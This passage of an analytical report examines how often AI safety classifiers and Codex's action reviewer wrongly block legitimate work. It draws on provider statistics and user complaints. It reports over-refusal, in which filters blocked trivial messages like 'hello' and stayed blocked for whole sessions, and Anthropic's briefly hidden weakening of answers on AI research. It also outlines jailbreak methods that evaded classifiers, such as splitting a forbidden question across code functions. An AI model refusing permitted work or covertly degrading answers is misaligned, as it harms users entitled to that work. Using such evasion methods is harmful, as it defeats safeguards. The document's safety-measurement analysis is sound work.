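Trębacz and colleagues tested Codex's reviewer, which then ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, on a sample of requests from March 2026 that OpenAI employees had approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests, so its false-positive rate was 0.9% if all of them were harmless. The true rate may be lower, because some of the denials may have been correct. Users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, according to Trębacz and colleagues.

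The 0.9% figure for Codex and the 0.4% figure for Claude Code aren't directly comparable as error rates, because the two reviewers check different kinds of actions. Codex's reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox or cross some other boundary, while Claude Code's checks most shell commands, including many trivial ones that are easy to approve. As a share of all 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot, the Codex reviewer's denials are only 0.07%.

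Codex's reviewer missed 9.7% of dangerous actions in synthetic overeager cases and 0.7% in synthetic attacks with planted instructions. Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of overeager actions, but the two overeager rates can't be compared directly because Anthropic used 52 real cases and each company chose its own test cases.

### The Codex regression of July 2026

A new prompt can abruptly change a reviewer's error rates, even if the model stays the same. In July 2026 OpenAI gave Codex's reviewer a new prompt and withdrew it within days. The fullest account is Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a post on a blog about Codex. ("Guardian" is the reviewer's name in Codex's code.) According to Vaughan, the new prompt arrived with version 0.144.0 on 9 July. Vaughan says the reviewer then began to mistake ordinary pushes to private repositories for attempts to steal data, package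 publishing for an attack on the software supply chain, and the routine replacement of passwords and keys for theft. Version 0.144.2 restored the old prompt on 13 July.

The rollback is the best-supported part of this account. Vaughan quotes OpenAI's release note for version 0.144.2, in which OpenAI says it restored the previous policy, request format and tool behaviour "after rolling back a prompting regression". Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026), an entry in a third-party release tracker, also dates the faulty version to 9 July. The tracker's list of changes doesn't mention the reviewer's prompt, but it covers only the step from the last test version to the stable release, so the new prompt could have arrived in an earlier test version.

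Vaughan is the only source for the claim about blocked pushes. The quoted release note doesn't explain what had gone wrong, and "regression" could also mean that the reviewer had let dangerous actions through or had failed to return usable answers. Vaughan cites the release notes for 0.144.0 for the blocked pushes, but release notes are unlikely to include complaints about a version that had only just come out. Vaughan gives no source for the blocked packages and passwords.

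OpenAI's issue tracker does not settle the matter. Vaughan lists several complaints from it, including one dated 11 July, when the faulty version was current. But their titles concern cybersecurity warnings and flagged accounts, which come from Codex's separate content filter, and no title mentions a blocked push. *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144*, a code change by OpenAI developer sayan-oai, updated some of the reviewer's settings for the same series of versions, but its summary does not mention the regression either.

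Vaughan's account is still plausible. A push sends code to another computer, and OpenAI's policy tells the reviewer to block the sending of private data to untrusted destinations. A routine push differs from a theft in who controls the destination, which the command may not show. Anthropic handles this by making an exception for the working branch and checking where the code is going. A prompt that described data theft slightly too broadly could easily cause the errors Vaughan describes. Vaughan calls the false-positive rate "catastrophic" but gives no count of blocked pushes or affected users, so how often the errors happened is unknown.

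Tests can catch an error of this size even though, as Vaughan argues, they can't guarantee that a new prompt will be an improvement. OpenAI already had a sample of requests that employees had approved. If the new prompt really did block ordinary pushes, running it on a sample that included some would probably have shown approvals falling below 99.1%. It is unclear whether OpenAI ran such a test before the release. The reviewer's policy is public, so outsiders could also compare the two versions and try both on the same set of pushes.

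False blocks can also make people less safe by encouraging them to turn the reviewer off. On 16 July, three days after the rollback, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. This had happened most often when users ran Codex without the sandbox or the reviewer. There is no evidence that the regression led these users to turn them off, but many developers choose to work without review. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off in the period before auto mode became the default.

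## Rates that providers publish for their content filters

Users can't turn off a provider's content filter as they can an action reviewer, and only the provider can see everything the filter stops. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on the figures providers choose to publish. Anthropic reports its figures in several units, including conversations, queries, sessions and shares of traffic. OpenAI says its safeguards affect a "very small portion of traffic" without giving a number, and "traffic" could mean requests, sessions or tokens.

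### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) introduced the method that Anthropic modelled its current filters on. A constitution is a list of plain-language rules about which topics are permitted and which are forbidden. The constitution for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping to purify restricted chemicals.

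A language model without safety training writes sample requests and answers based on these rules. The researchers translate and paraphrase the samples, wrap some of them in known jailbreaks, and add a pool of harmless text. They train two classifiers on this data. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the main model writes it and estimates after each token how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops.

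The permitted topics help prevent over-refusal. In early experiments, the researchers found topics that a classifier wrongly blocked, added them to the permitted list and retrained the classifier, which reduced false positives.

The first prototype of Anthropic's safety classifiers refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version, limited to chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could easily be 0.2 or 0.5 points. In a separate test, the model blocked 95% of attempted jailbreaks with the classifiers and 14% without them. The false-positive rate also depends on what the filter covers. It was about 1.74% when the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, which also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

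Developers also partly choose the false positive rate. Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible within fixed limits on false positives, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on public logs of multi-turn chats. The Claude.ai result mostly confirms that this limit also held for Anthropic's own chat users. None of the limits covered agent sessions.

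### Judging an answer together with its prompt

Separate classifiers for prompts and answers missed some attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a forbidden question into pieces, scattered them through the functions of a computer program, and asked the model to reassemble the question and answer it. Others told the model to use innocent names for dangerous chemicals, which made the answer look harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt.

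The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then uses it as context to check the answer as it is generated. Refusals did not rise in the researchers' comparison, although extra context can cause extra errors. The table gives compute use relative to the oldest design, which is set at 100.

| System | Production queries refused | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Computing cost |
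|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 18.7 | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 8.9 | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 8.8 | 28 |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 0.050% | 5.1 | 3.5 |

The probe in the last row is a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity. It takes almost no extra compute because the model already produces that activity while writing its answer. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The system refuses only 0.05% of queries, so about 99% of the escalated ones get through. The researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't cause a block. They also penalised confident false alarms heavily, because one flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

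The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in which the filter recorded what it would have blocked without blocking it. Cunningham and colleagues' own table supports a fall in refusals of about a third, since their version of the older design refused 0.073% of queries. Their comparison with the 0.38% in the first paper suggests a fall of almost 90%, but that paper counted conversations rather than queries, and each conversation may contain many queries.

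The 0.05% includes both correct and mistaken refusals. Very few people ask Claude for help with weapons of mass destruction, so most of these refusals are probably mistakes, and the figure is a reasonable estimate of the false-positive rate for an average query. It is less informative about agents because the paper gives no separate rate for them. The researchers calibrated the classifiers on public chat logs, which look quite different from a coding agent's history.

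### Fable 5 and the 5% of sessions

Anthropic's filters became much broader with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Separate classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Flagged requests went to the less capable Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

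The figure is a share of all Fable sessions, most of which presumably had nothing to do with security or biology. Anthropic published it on launch day and attributed it to "early data", so it probably reflects little use by the general public. It doesn't separate correct flags from mistaken ones, or chat from Claude Code. A session with one fallback also counts the same as a session with fifty.

The 5% rate is per session and the earlier 0.05% rate is per query, which could account for much of the hundredfold gap between them. If a filter flagged 0.05% of queries at random, it would interrupt 4.9% of sessions that had 100 queries each. Flags aren't random, and Fable's filters were certainly stricter than the earlier ones, since Anthropic deliberately sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. But the two rates aren't enough to work out how much stricter they were.

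### Limits that users could not see

According to Fable 5's system card, as quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would also limit the model's effectiveness, without telling the user, on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building systems for training them. The model would still answer, but less helpfully. Anthropic put the share of traffic affected by this safeguard at about 0.03%, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

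The first number is less reassuring given the second. If the affected organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, about 30% of their requests would have been affected. If they were heavy users who sent 1%, the share would be 3%, which is still far above the overall rate of 0.03%.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days, after many users objected. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 11 June, the company said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API users would receive a reason for the refusal. It said it had hidden the limits because people can probe a visible safeguard, which therefore has to be robust. It could target an invisible one more narrowly, according to the statement, and release it quickly "with very few false positives".

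A user who sees each block can reword the request until it passes, and so learn what the filter allows. A provider can make this harder by blocking a wider range of similar requests, but many of those will be legitimate. If the user never learns that the filter has acted, a narrower filter may be enough. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers to respond to new threats.

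However, users could not check the claim of very few false positives while the limits were hidden. A researcher who received a deliberately weakened answer might have blamed the model, the prompt or the harness. In a long agent session, the weakened answer would also have stayed in the history and could have affected later steps. Making the filter visible may have increased the number of false positives, but it also let users notice and report them.

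### A stricter filter in July and a looser one in August

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 past its safeguards to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the classifier also flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not give the size of the increase. The "less than 5%" figure predates this change, so it may understate how often the filter interrupted coders that summer.

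The extra protection may have been small, because Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. An attacker blocked on Fable 5 could have used one of those models instead.

According to the same announcement, some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably benign but not clearly safe, a band it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release, so that fewer harmful requests would get through and a minor jailbreak would reach only low-risk material. A better classifier could narrow the margin, but any margin will block some legitimate work even when the filter performs as designed.

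According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then narrowed what it blocked in August. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks across its products fell by about 85%.

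The improvement was mainly in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. If 85 of every 100 fallbacks had come from questions about symptoms, lab results or homework, and the new classifier let through all of those but none of the research requests, fallbacks would fall by 85% and a virologist would notice no change. The real split is unknown, so a biologist can't assume that fallbacks in laboratory work fell by close to the average.

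### The 60% reduction with Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. According to The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs*, Anthropic reported 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session than with the previous Fable 5 safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the same figure and an 85% reduction for biology. The biology figure probably repeats the August result, because Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

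The June figure is the share of all sessions with at least one fallback, for all three classifiers, while the September figure is an average number of cybersecurity interventions in one product. Multiplying the two therefore doesn't show that only 2% of sessions are now affected. The average could fall by 60% even if the same sessions were affected as before, if each had fewer interventions. Also, if the "previous" baseline is the filter introduced in July, part of the reduction may only have undone the increase that came with that filter.

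The 60% fall in cybersecurity interventions came partly from a policy change, though Data Science Dojo describes it as a fall in "false positives". According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 had restricted. It still blocks the search for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more useful to attackers. Some of the interventions that disappeared were therefore correct under the old policy.

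An invented example shows how much this could matter. The numbers are interventions in the same amount of work before and after an update.

| Reason for the intervention | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 10 | 10 |
| Search for flaws in source code, newly permitted | 50 | 0 |
| Mistake under both policies | 40 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

Interventions fall by 60%, but mistakes under both policies fall by only 25%. A security engineer who had always considered the source-code blocks mistaken would count 90 false positives before and 30 after, a fall of two-thirds. Both counts are legitimate, but the 25% fall measures whether the classifier follows the policy more accurately, while the two-thirds fall measures how much less often it interrupts honest work.

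The system card defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", and says separately that a wider safety margin will continue to block some benign uses. On a strict reading, blocks within the margin are intentional and so don't count as false positives. But Anthropic's announcements of 30 June and 7 August called such blocks false positives. A future claim of fewer false positives could therefore leave out many of the blocks that users complain about.

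### Why an intervention rate is not a false-positive rate

An intervention rate is the share of all items, harmful and benign, that a filter acts on. With *p*, *m* and *f* again standing for the share of harmful items, the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate, it is

*I* = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The first part is harm that the filter caught, and the second is legitimate work that it interrupted. A provider can measure *I* by counting, but it can't know *f* until someone decides which items were benign.

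An intervention rate *I* does limit how high the false-positive rate can be. The false-positive rate can't exceed *I*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, and this limit is close to *I* when harmful requests are rare. If filters interrupted fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions and few sessions were harmful, the filters interrupted at most slightly more than 5% of benign sessions.

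A change in the intervention rate is harder to interpret, because the rate would also fall if the filter missed more harm, if fewer attackers used the model, or if frustrated security engineers moved their work to other models. The first explanation is unlikely for Fable 5.1, whose classifiers flagged essentially all of the harmful examples in Anthropic's coverage test. The last is harder to rule out, and it would lower the rate without making the filter any more accurate.

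The system card also reports that Fable 5.1 refused 0% of benign prompts through the API and 0.34% on claude.ai, but these rates cover only the model's own refusals.

The company also measured something much closer to a false-positive rate. It sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive, such as fixing a known vulnerability or responding to an incident. It then compared how much of this work each model's filters would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. This is better evidence of improvement than the 60% figure because all the sessions counted are supposed to be benign.

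The measurement still has two weaknesses. The grader applied Anthropic's policy, so it could share the classifier's blind spots. People who chose Opus for security work may also have asked for different things from those who chose Fable. Anthropic could check the measurement by having reviewers with security experience label a random sample of interrupted Fable sessions. When it launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days, partly to identify false positives.

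### High rates behind a low average

A filter's average interruption rate over all users can be low even when it makes one kind of work almost impossible. Suppose that 4% of sessions involve security or biology, and the filter interrupts all of them but only 1% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.04 × 100% + 0.96 × 1%, or 4.96%. Anthropic could truthfully say that its filters affect less than 5% of sessions, even though every security engineer and biologist would find the model unusable for their work.

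The first Constitutional Classifiers paper provides real numbers of this kind. Sharma and colleagues ran their chemical weapons filter on four sets of material:

| Material | Extra refusals or false positives |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Multiple-choice chemistry questions from the MMLU exam set | 1.50% |
| Users' chats about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Advanced chemistry questions from the GPQA exam set | 26.05% |

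The same filter barely affected the average user but blocked about a quarter of the advanced chemistry questions. These exam questions have no connection to weapons, so the label "benign" is less debatable for them than for the biology benchmarks.

Outside tests of Fable 5 found a similar contrast. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It fell back on every task in ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, its score dropped from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so the filters must have stopped at least about 38% of the questions. Benchmark tasks are harder and more technical than most everyday requests, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's figure of less than 5%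 of sessions. But they may be closer to what a chemist or specialist programmer experienced.

Sharma and colleagues found that among classifiers equally good at stopping attacks, the larger ones generally had fewer false positives on the chemistry questions. The small classifiers probably lacked the chemistry knowledge to tell an unusual but harmless question from a dangerous one, and a more capable classifier could correct that kind of error. It would not restore access to virology or molecular design on Fable 5, because Anthropic blocks those topics on purpose.

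## What users report about content filters in agent sessions

Complaints come almost entirely from the users whom a filter stops most often, and an average over all sessions can hide how often it stops them. Many complaints also describe what the agent was doing when it was blocked, which published rates leave out. But complaints are weak evidence of how often blocks happen. People rarely post about sessions that went well, so there is no total number of sessions from which to calculate a rate, and those who complain may do riskier work than those who don't. Users also can't see what text the filter read or how it scored that text, so they may be wrong about why it made a mistake even when they are right that it did.

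### Thirty complaints in one month

The Register, a technology news site, counted complaints about policy blocks among the bug reports on Claude Code's GitHub page. According to a summary of its article, *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (yurukusa, 2026), the count rose from two or three a month in mid-2025 to more than 30 in April 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.7. Another summary, SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, dates the start of the increase to October 2025.

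The increase is too large to be chance, but it could have several causes. If Claude Code's use had tripled and blocks had stayed equally common, the April count would have been about eight. A stricter filter probably explains part of the rest. Cursor's staff say the cybersecurity safeguards are stricter in Opus 4.7 than in 4.6. One Cursor user got an error on every request to Opus 4.7 in a project that had run on 4.6 for weeks without trouble. The user changed the model but kept the same project and harness, so this report is among the closest of these complaints to a controlled comparison. But the increase began six months before Opus 4.7, so that model can't explain all of it.

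The count surely misses many blocks. Most people who hit an error don't file a bug report, and yurukusa asks readers to add their case to an existing report instead of opening a new one. Users also don't see every block. According to Anthropic's list of Claude Code errors, Claude Code resends a request once if the output filter stops a response early enough, and shows an error only if the filter stops the second response too.

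Some complaints about "policy" errors may have nothing to do with dangerous content. Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* explains that this message generally comes from the company's efforts to stop Claude from reproducing existing material. Administrators at a company that uses Claude Code can also set up their own policy check, and its denials appear as API errors. A user could easily mistake either error for a cybersecurity block.

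SC Media reports a similar mix of cases. Claude refused to process prompts in Russian and flagged material from a cybersecurity lab. Anthropic's systems also failed to recognise some users' approved exemptions for security work when those users used the API. In those cases the classifier may have classified the content correctly, and the failure was in checking who had permission.

### Sessions that stay blocked

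In April 2026, the technology news site PiunikaWeb reported that Claude Code had begun blocking security researchers on tasks that had worked days earlier. One of them, Tim Becker, tried to resume several exploit-development sessions and got the same error every time. If the earlier conversation contained something Claude flagged as a violation, even a simple follow-up could fail, and researchers had to start over.

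Harnesses resend a session's history, which would explain this. When a provider tightens its filter, the new version also checks old sessions when someone resumes them, so a passage that was acceptable when the user wrote it can block the session a week later.

Flagging Becker's exploit work was not clearly a false positive, because Anthropic's rules restrict some of that work. Becker objects that real attackers run their own models and wouldn't reveal an unknown flaw to Anthropic. Even if the policy is bad for that reason, the filter may have applied it accurately. The objection also overlooks less skilled attackers, who may have no secret flaws to protect. The rejected follow-ups are better evidence of over-refusal.

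yurukusa, who maintains free add-ons for Claude Code and sells a monthly digest about its safety, lists more ordinary cases from GitHub. Users hit blocks while installing software on their own circuit boards, hardening their own programs and running routine checks on a server. In the server case, one command had printed a blocklist 17,000 lines long. After the first block, some users found that even "ok" failed.

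Anthropic's developer guide confirms that refusals continue until the software resets the conversation. yurukusa also says that the filter becomes more sensitive as security terms build up in a session, until a harmless sentence sets it off. That is possible, but a single flagged passage that stays in the conversation would look the same to the user. Removing passages one at a time could help distinguish the two explanations. If removing any one of several passages ended the block, accumulation would be the better explanation. Nobody appears to have tried this on the blocked sessions.

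A second wave of complaints in June 2026 doesn't fit the accumulation theory well. In *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, yurukusa describes blocks on ordinary database code, on a command that shows the state of a code repository, and, once the filter had fired, on the message "hi". yurukusa concludes that vocabulary isn't the cause. That conclusion is too strong because it considers only the newest message, and the filter may have reacted to something earlier or to text that the harness added.

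The timing of the reports is better evidence of the cause than the wording. yurukusa cites four reports of the June problem, numbered 65846, 65866, 65867 and 65873. GitHub numbers a project's bug reports and proposed code changes in one sequence, so at most 24 other items came between the first and the last, and people must have filed the four close together. A change to the filter or to Claude Code would produce a burst like this, but it would be an odd coincidence if four users had independently chosen alarming words at about the same time.

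### What Cursor's staff and users say about the cause

The largest collection of complaints from users of third-party harnesses is *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, an April 2026 thread on Cursor's forum. Anthropic's filter blocked one user who was building a web calculator. Another user, who was writing a work scheduler for an assembly line, gave up after the filter blocked the message "hello!". The filter repeatedly blocked a third user's "Go ahead.", which was meant to approve a plan Opus 4.7 had just proposed.

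In *Claude opus 4.7*, the user who couldn't get Opus to flip a true-or-false setting reported that the error became more frequent even when they repeated the same prompt. This could be because the session history was growing or because Anthropic was adjusting the filter at the time. The user identified the model as both "claude-opus-4-5" and "opus 4.7", so it isn't certain which one was running.

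Some users suspected that Cursor was causing the error. One noticed that it appeared when the agent was about to ask a question or open a file. Another wondered whether Anthropic was trying to push people away from Cursor and towards its own products. The error was confusing because its title named Anthropic but its internal code was "ERROR_OPENAI". A Cursor employee replied that the block came directly from Anthropic and that Cursor could not influence it.

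The reply is credible on that point and matches the wording of the error. Cursor's staff also blamed the surrounding chat and code, but they have offered other explanations elsewhere on the forum. In *We are unable to complete this request*, a staff member recalls a block on someone building a game that used words like "explode" or "destroy". In *Latest upgrade / Request blocked by Anthropic / Linux 3.4.20*, staff suggest that huge binary files can trigger the filter. The user in that thread had changed nothing and said everything still seemed to work despite the warning. Staff thought it was probably a false positive and suggested asking Anthropic.

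Each explanation could be right for a different session. But none comes from someone who could look up the filter's decision, so a staff reply on Cursor's forum should count for much less than one from Anthropic.

Claude Code users sometimes get more information. Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* reproduces an error message that includes the category and a link to an application for the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic approved Helton for "Dual-use cybersecurity activities" within a few days, with a caveat. yurukusa says the programme often turns down individual developers automatically. Without published approval rates, it is unclear which experience is more typical.

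A participant in *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"* pointed out that people use up credits explaining a request that was legitimate from the start. Counting blocked requests doesn't measure these lost credits, and neither does counting unfinished jobs if the user gets past the block and finishes.

### Details that change how a block looks

A user's summary of the blocked work may be milder than the request itself. In *Agent subagent triggered false refusal for "vulnerability scanning"*, the Antigravity user whose subagent refused to scan for vulnerabilities describes the job as "literally just" checking for missing imports and unhandled exceptions, leaving out the security issues mentioned in the original request. The user was probably being honest, since ordinary bugs may have been what they cared about, but the refusal would seem much stranger to someone who read only the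 summary.

This post includes both versions, but most complaints contain only the summary or only the last message. A complaint like "it blocked me for saying hello" may therefore be accurate and still omit what triggered the filter.

One Cursor user changed their mind about a block after thinking about the context, and decided that Opus 4.7 "was right in blocking my request". The project used AI to analyse surveillance footage, and an earlier version had included a prompt that used one bias to counteract another, so the user thought the work could look like an attempt to build prejudice into the system. The user still thought the guardrails were "off" in general and complained that the blocks were making it harder to audit the AI's output.

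This user's theory also differs from that of Cursor's staff, who blamed cybersecurity safeguards. The user had also noticed problems around passwords and keys, which fits the staff's explanation better. So even a careful user who accepts that a block was justified may be wrong about why it happened.

### GPT-5.3-Codex requests sent to GPT-5.2

OpenAI's rerouting in February 2026 left clearer evidence, because users could find out which model had answered. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its policy for severe risks. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company used classifiers to detect suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at security work. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifiers might also flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

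On 12 February a user noticed that Codex had become much slower in the afternoon and "got very different feeling". The user turned on Codex's logs and posted a line from them in *Ask HN* (2026), a question on the discussion site Hacker News. The line recorded a completed response from "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11".

The slowdown alone is weak evidence that OpenAI switched models. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor and guessed that launch-day demand was the cause. The model name in the log is much stronger evidence because it shows that GPT-5.2 produced the response, though it doesn't show why OpenAI switched.

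The user called the rerouting silent, and for many people it probably was. OpenAI said at the time that only the latest test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed a notice, with other versions to follow within days. Developers who used the API were due to get a "cyber_policy" error if their traffic exceeded OpenAI's thresholds. An error stops the work, but the developer knows about it, whereas after an unannounced switch an agent can run for hours on a weaker model without its user knowing why the code has got worse.

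Some of these switches may have come from a software bug. In a Hacker News thread that usefulposter started, connorshinn wrote that a bug had made OpenAI flag some users for cyber abuse by mistake, that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it, and that most people didn't need to do anything. The claim is plausible but poorly supported, because connorshinn doesn't claim to work for OpenAI and OpenAI doesn't mention a bug on its own page.

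If the commenter was right that a bug flagged people regardless of what they were doing, the February complaints show little about how accurately the classifier handles code. Otherwise, they are evidence that the classifier or its threshold was too strict. The *Ask HN* user was rerouted again on a later day, despite having verified with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access. That experience fits either explanation.

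OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* had warned that while the company calibrated the safeguards, they might affect developers doing security work. OpenAI also planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests, which would have spared users whose other work was harmless. But it still runs account-level checks for GPT-5.6. It says the new option to retry with a faster model won't silently switch models, which addresses part of what users objected to in February.

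### Later complaints about Codex

Codex users kept reporting false flags after February. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collected several from GitHub in April. One user was tidying up a user interface and had given no security-related prompts. Another was speeding up a machine-learning model for a competition on the data science site Kaggle. A third was reworking a graphical interface for a video downloader that used the person's own browser cookies.

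The last case has an obvious possible trigger, because thieves steal cookies to get into people's accounts. Vaughan's description of the first case includes no identifiable trigger. OpenAI's team replied to that report, "Thanks for reporting. This will help us tune our classifier", but didn't explain what caused the flag.

By August, Vaughan (2026) had cited six more GitHub reports in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* and listed words that supposedly trigger the classifier whatever the user's intention, including "secrets", "token", "sync" and "scan". This can't be literally true, because "token" and "sync" are so common in ordinary code that Codex would be close to unusable if either word were enough. Those words would also appear in most blocked sessions even if they had no effect, because they appear in most sessions. Showing that a word matters would require comparing blocked sessions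 with similar ones that passed, but users normally report only the blocked ones.

Vaughan also says that a single trigger can affect later, unrelated sessions on the same account. OpenAI's account-wide checks are supposed to start after many risky requests, not one, but both descriptions could be true. If OpenAI counts every resent copy of an alarming file, its systems would record dozens of risky requests during what the user remembers as one incident.

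The *Ask HN* user linked to GitHub item 11561 in February, and the highest number in Vaughan's August list is 37854, so people opened roughly 26,000 bug reports and code changes in about six months. Vaughan links to ten complaints about false flags and mentions "dozens". Even a hundred would be only about 0.4% of the total. This suggests that false flags were a small part of what people publicly submitted to Codex's developers. It doesn't show how many sessions the filter interrupted, especially because OpenAI asks users to report false positives through a private feedback command.

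OpenAI's clearest admission of error concerned the hobbyists mentioned earlier, who had received warnings or lost their Codex accounts while reverse engineering their own devices. According to *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), which summarises reporting by 404 Media, an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" on 26 October, adding that a fix was coming and that OpenAI allows reverse engineering with Codex. Most of these blocks were therefore almost certainly false positives by OpenAI's own standard, although some may have been intended.

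Claude Code users complained about blocks on the same kind of work, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reports such blocks with Opus 5.5. But 404 Media's article contains no comment from Anthropic, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic's filter was making the same mistake as OpenAI's or enforcing a stricter rule.

### Deliberate limits that look like errors

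Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5. A biologist could therefore fairly complain that the model was useless, but the complaint would not be evidence of a classifier error unless the blocked request had nothing to do with biology.

The protests about Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research were unusual because users couldn't notice the limits in use and knew of them only from Anthropic's system card. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison quotes the company's apology: "We made the wrong tradeoff". Researchers who study the alignment of language models had reason to worry, since training and testing such models can look like developing them. But the protests don't show how many of these researchers received weakened answers.

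That suspicion came back in November, when Pietro Schirano, a developer who lists past contract work for Anthropic, wrote that Claude models would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of machine-learning research. Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", meaning while the model is in use (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*). He added that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, including work on kernels, the low-level programs that make models run efficiently.

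Both of them could be right. Schirano may have noticed a real weakness and mistaken it for interference with each request. If so, loosening the content filter would do nothing, because the model would still lack the skill. Outsiders can't check the denial directly, and after the hidden limits in June, some users understandably doubt it. Still, it is a specific statement about the cause, and few of the other complaints received one.

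A rule against copying games caused a similar dispute. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, reports that the rule blocked developers even when a client had commissioned the work, with no exemption. One developer called it "a blanket category rule against ‘games’". Anthropic confirmed that it had introduced limits to prevent game cloning, as Tom's Hardware reported. If the rule has no exemption for commissioned copies, those blocks follow the policy, even if developers with contracts find them unreasonable. A block on an original game would be a false positive.

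These cases make it risky to count complaints by subject. A complaint like "Claude won't help with my game" could refer to this rule or to a filter that reacts to the word "explode".

### What the complaints add up to

Conclusions are strongest where a provider has confirmed what users describe. OpenAI rerouted Codex traffic and later admitted that most of its reverse-engineering blocks were mistakes. Anthropic's documentation explains why a session can stay blocked after one refusal. These confirmations, together with the many reports of blocks on trivial edits, are good evidence that filters stop ordinary agent work and that one flag can disrupt much more than one request.

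Thousands more complaints like these wouldn't be enough to calculate a false-positive rate. They also wouldn't show that third-party harnesses do worse than the providers' own, because Cursor users post their complaints on Cursor's forum and Claude Code's GitHub page has similar ones.

The causes would be much easier to establish, because a provider that still has a blocked request could use its ID to check which filter fired and what text it had scanned. Several Cursor users posted these IDs, Claude Code shows one with each block, and OpenAI asks for one when users contact support. Checking the 30 or so complaints from April 2026 would be a small job for Anthropic, and publishing even a summary of the results would replace most of the guesswork on these forums.

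## Cases in which filters reacted to the harness itself

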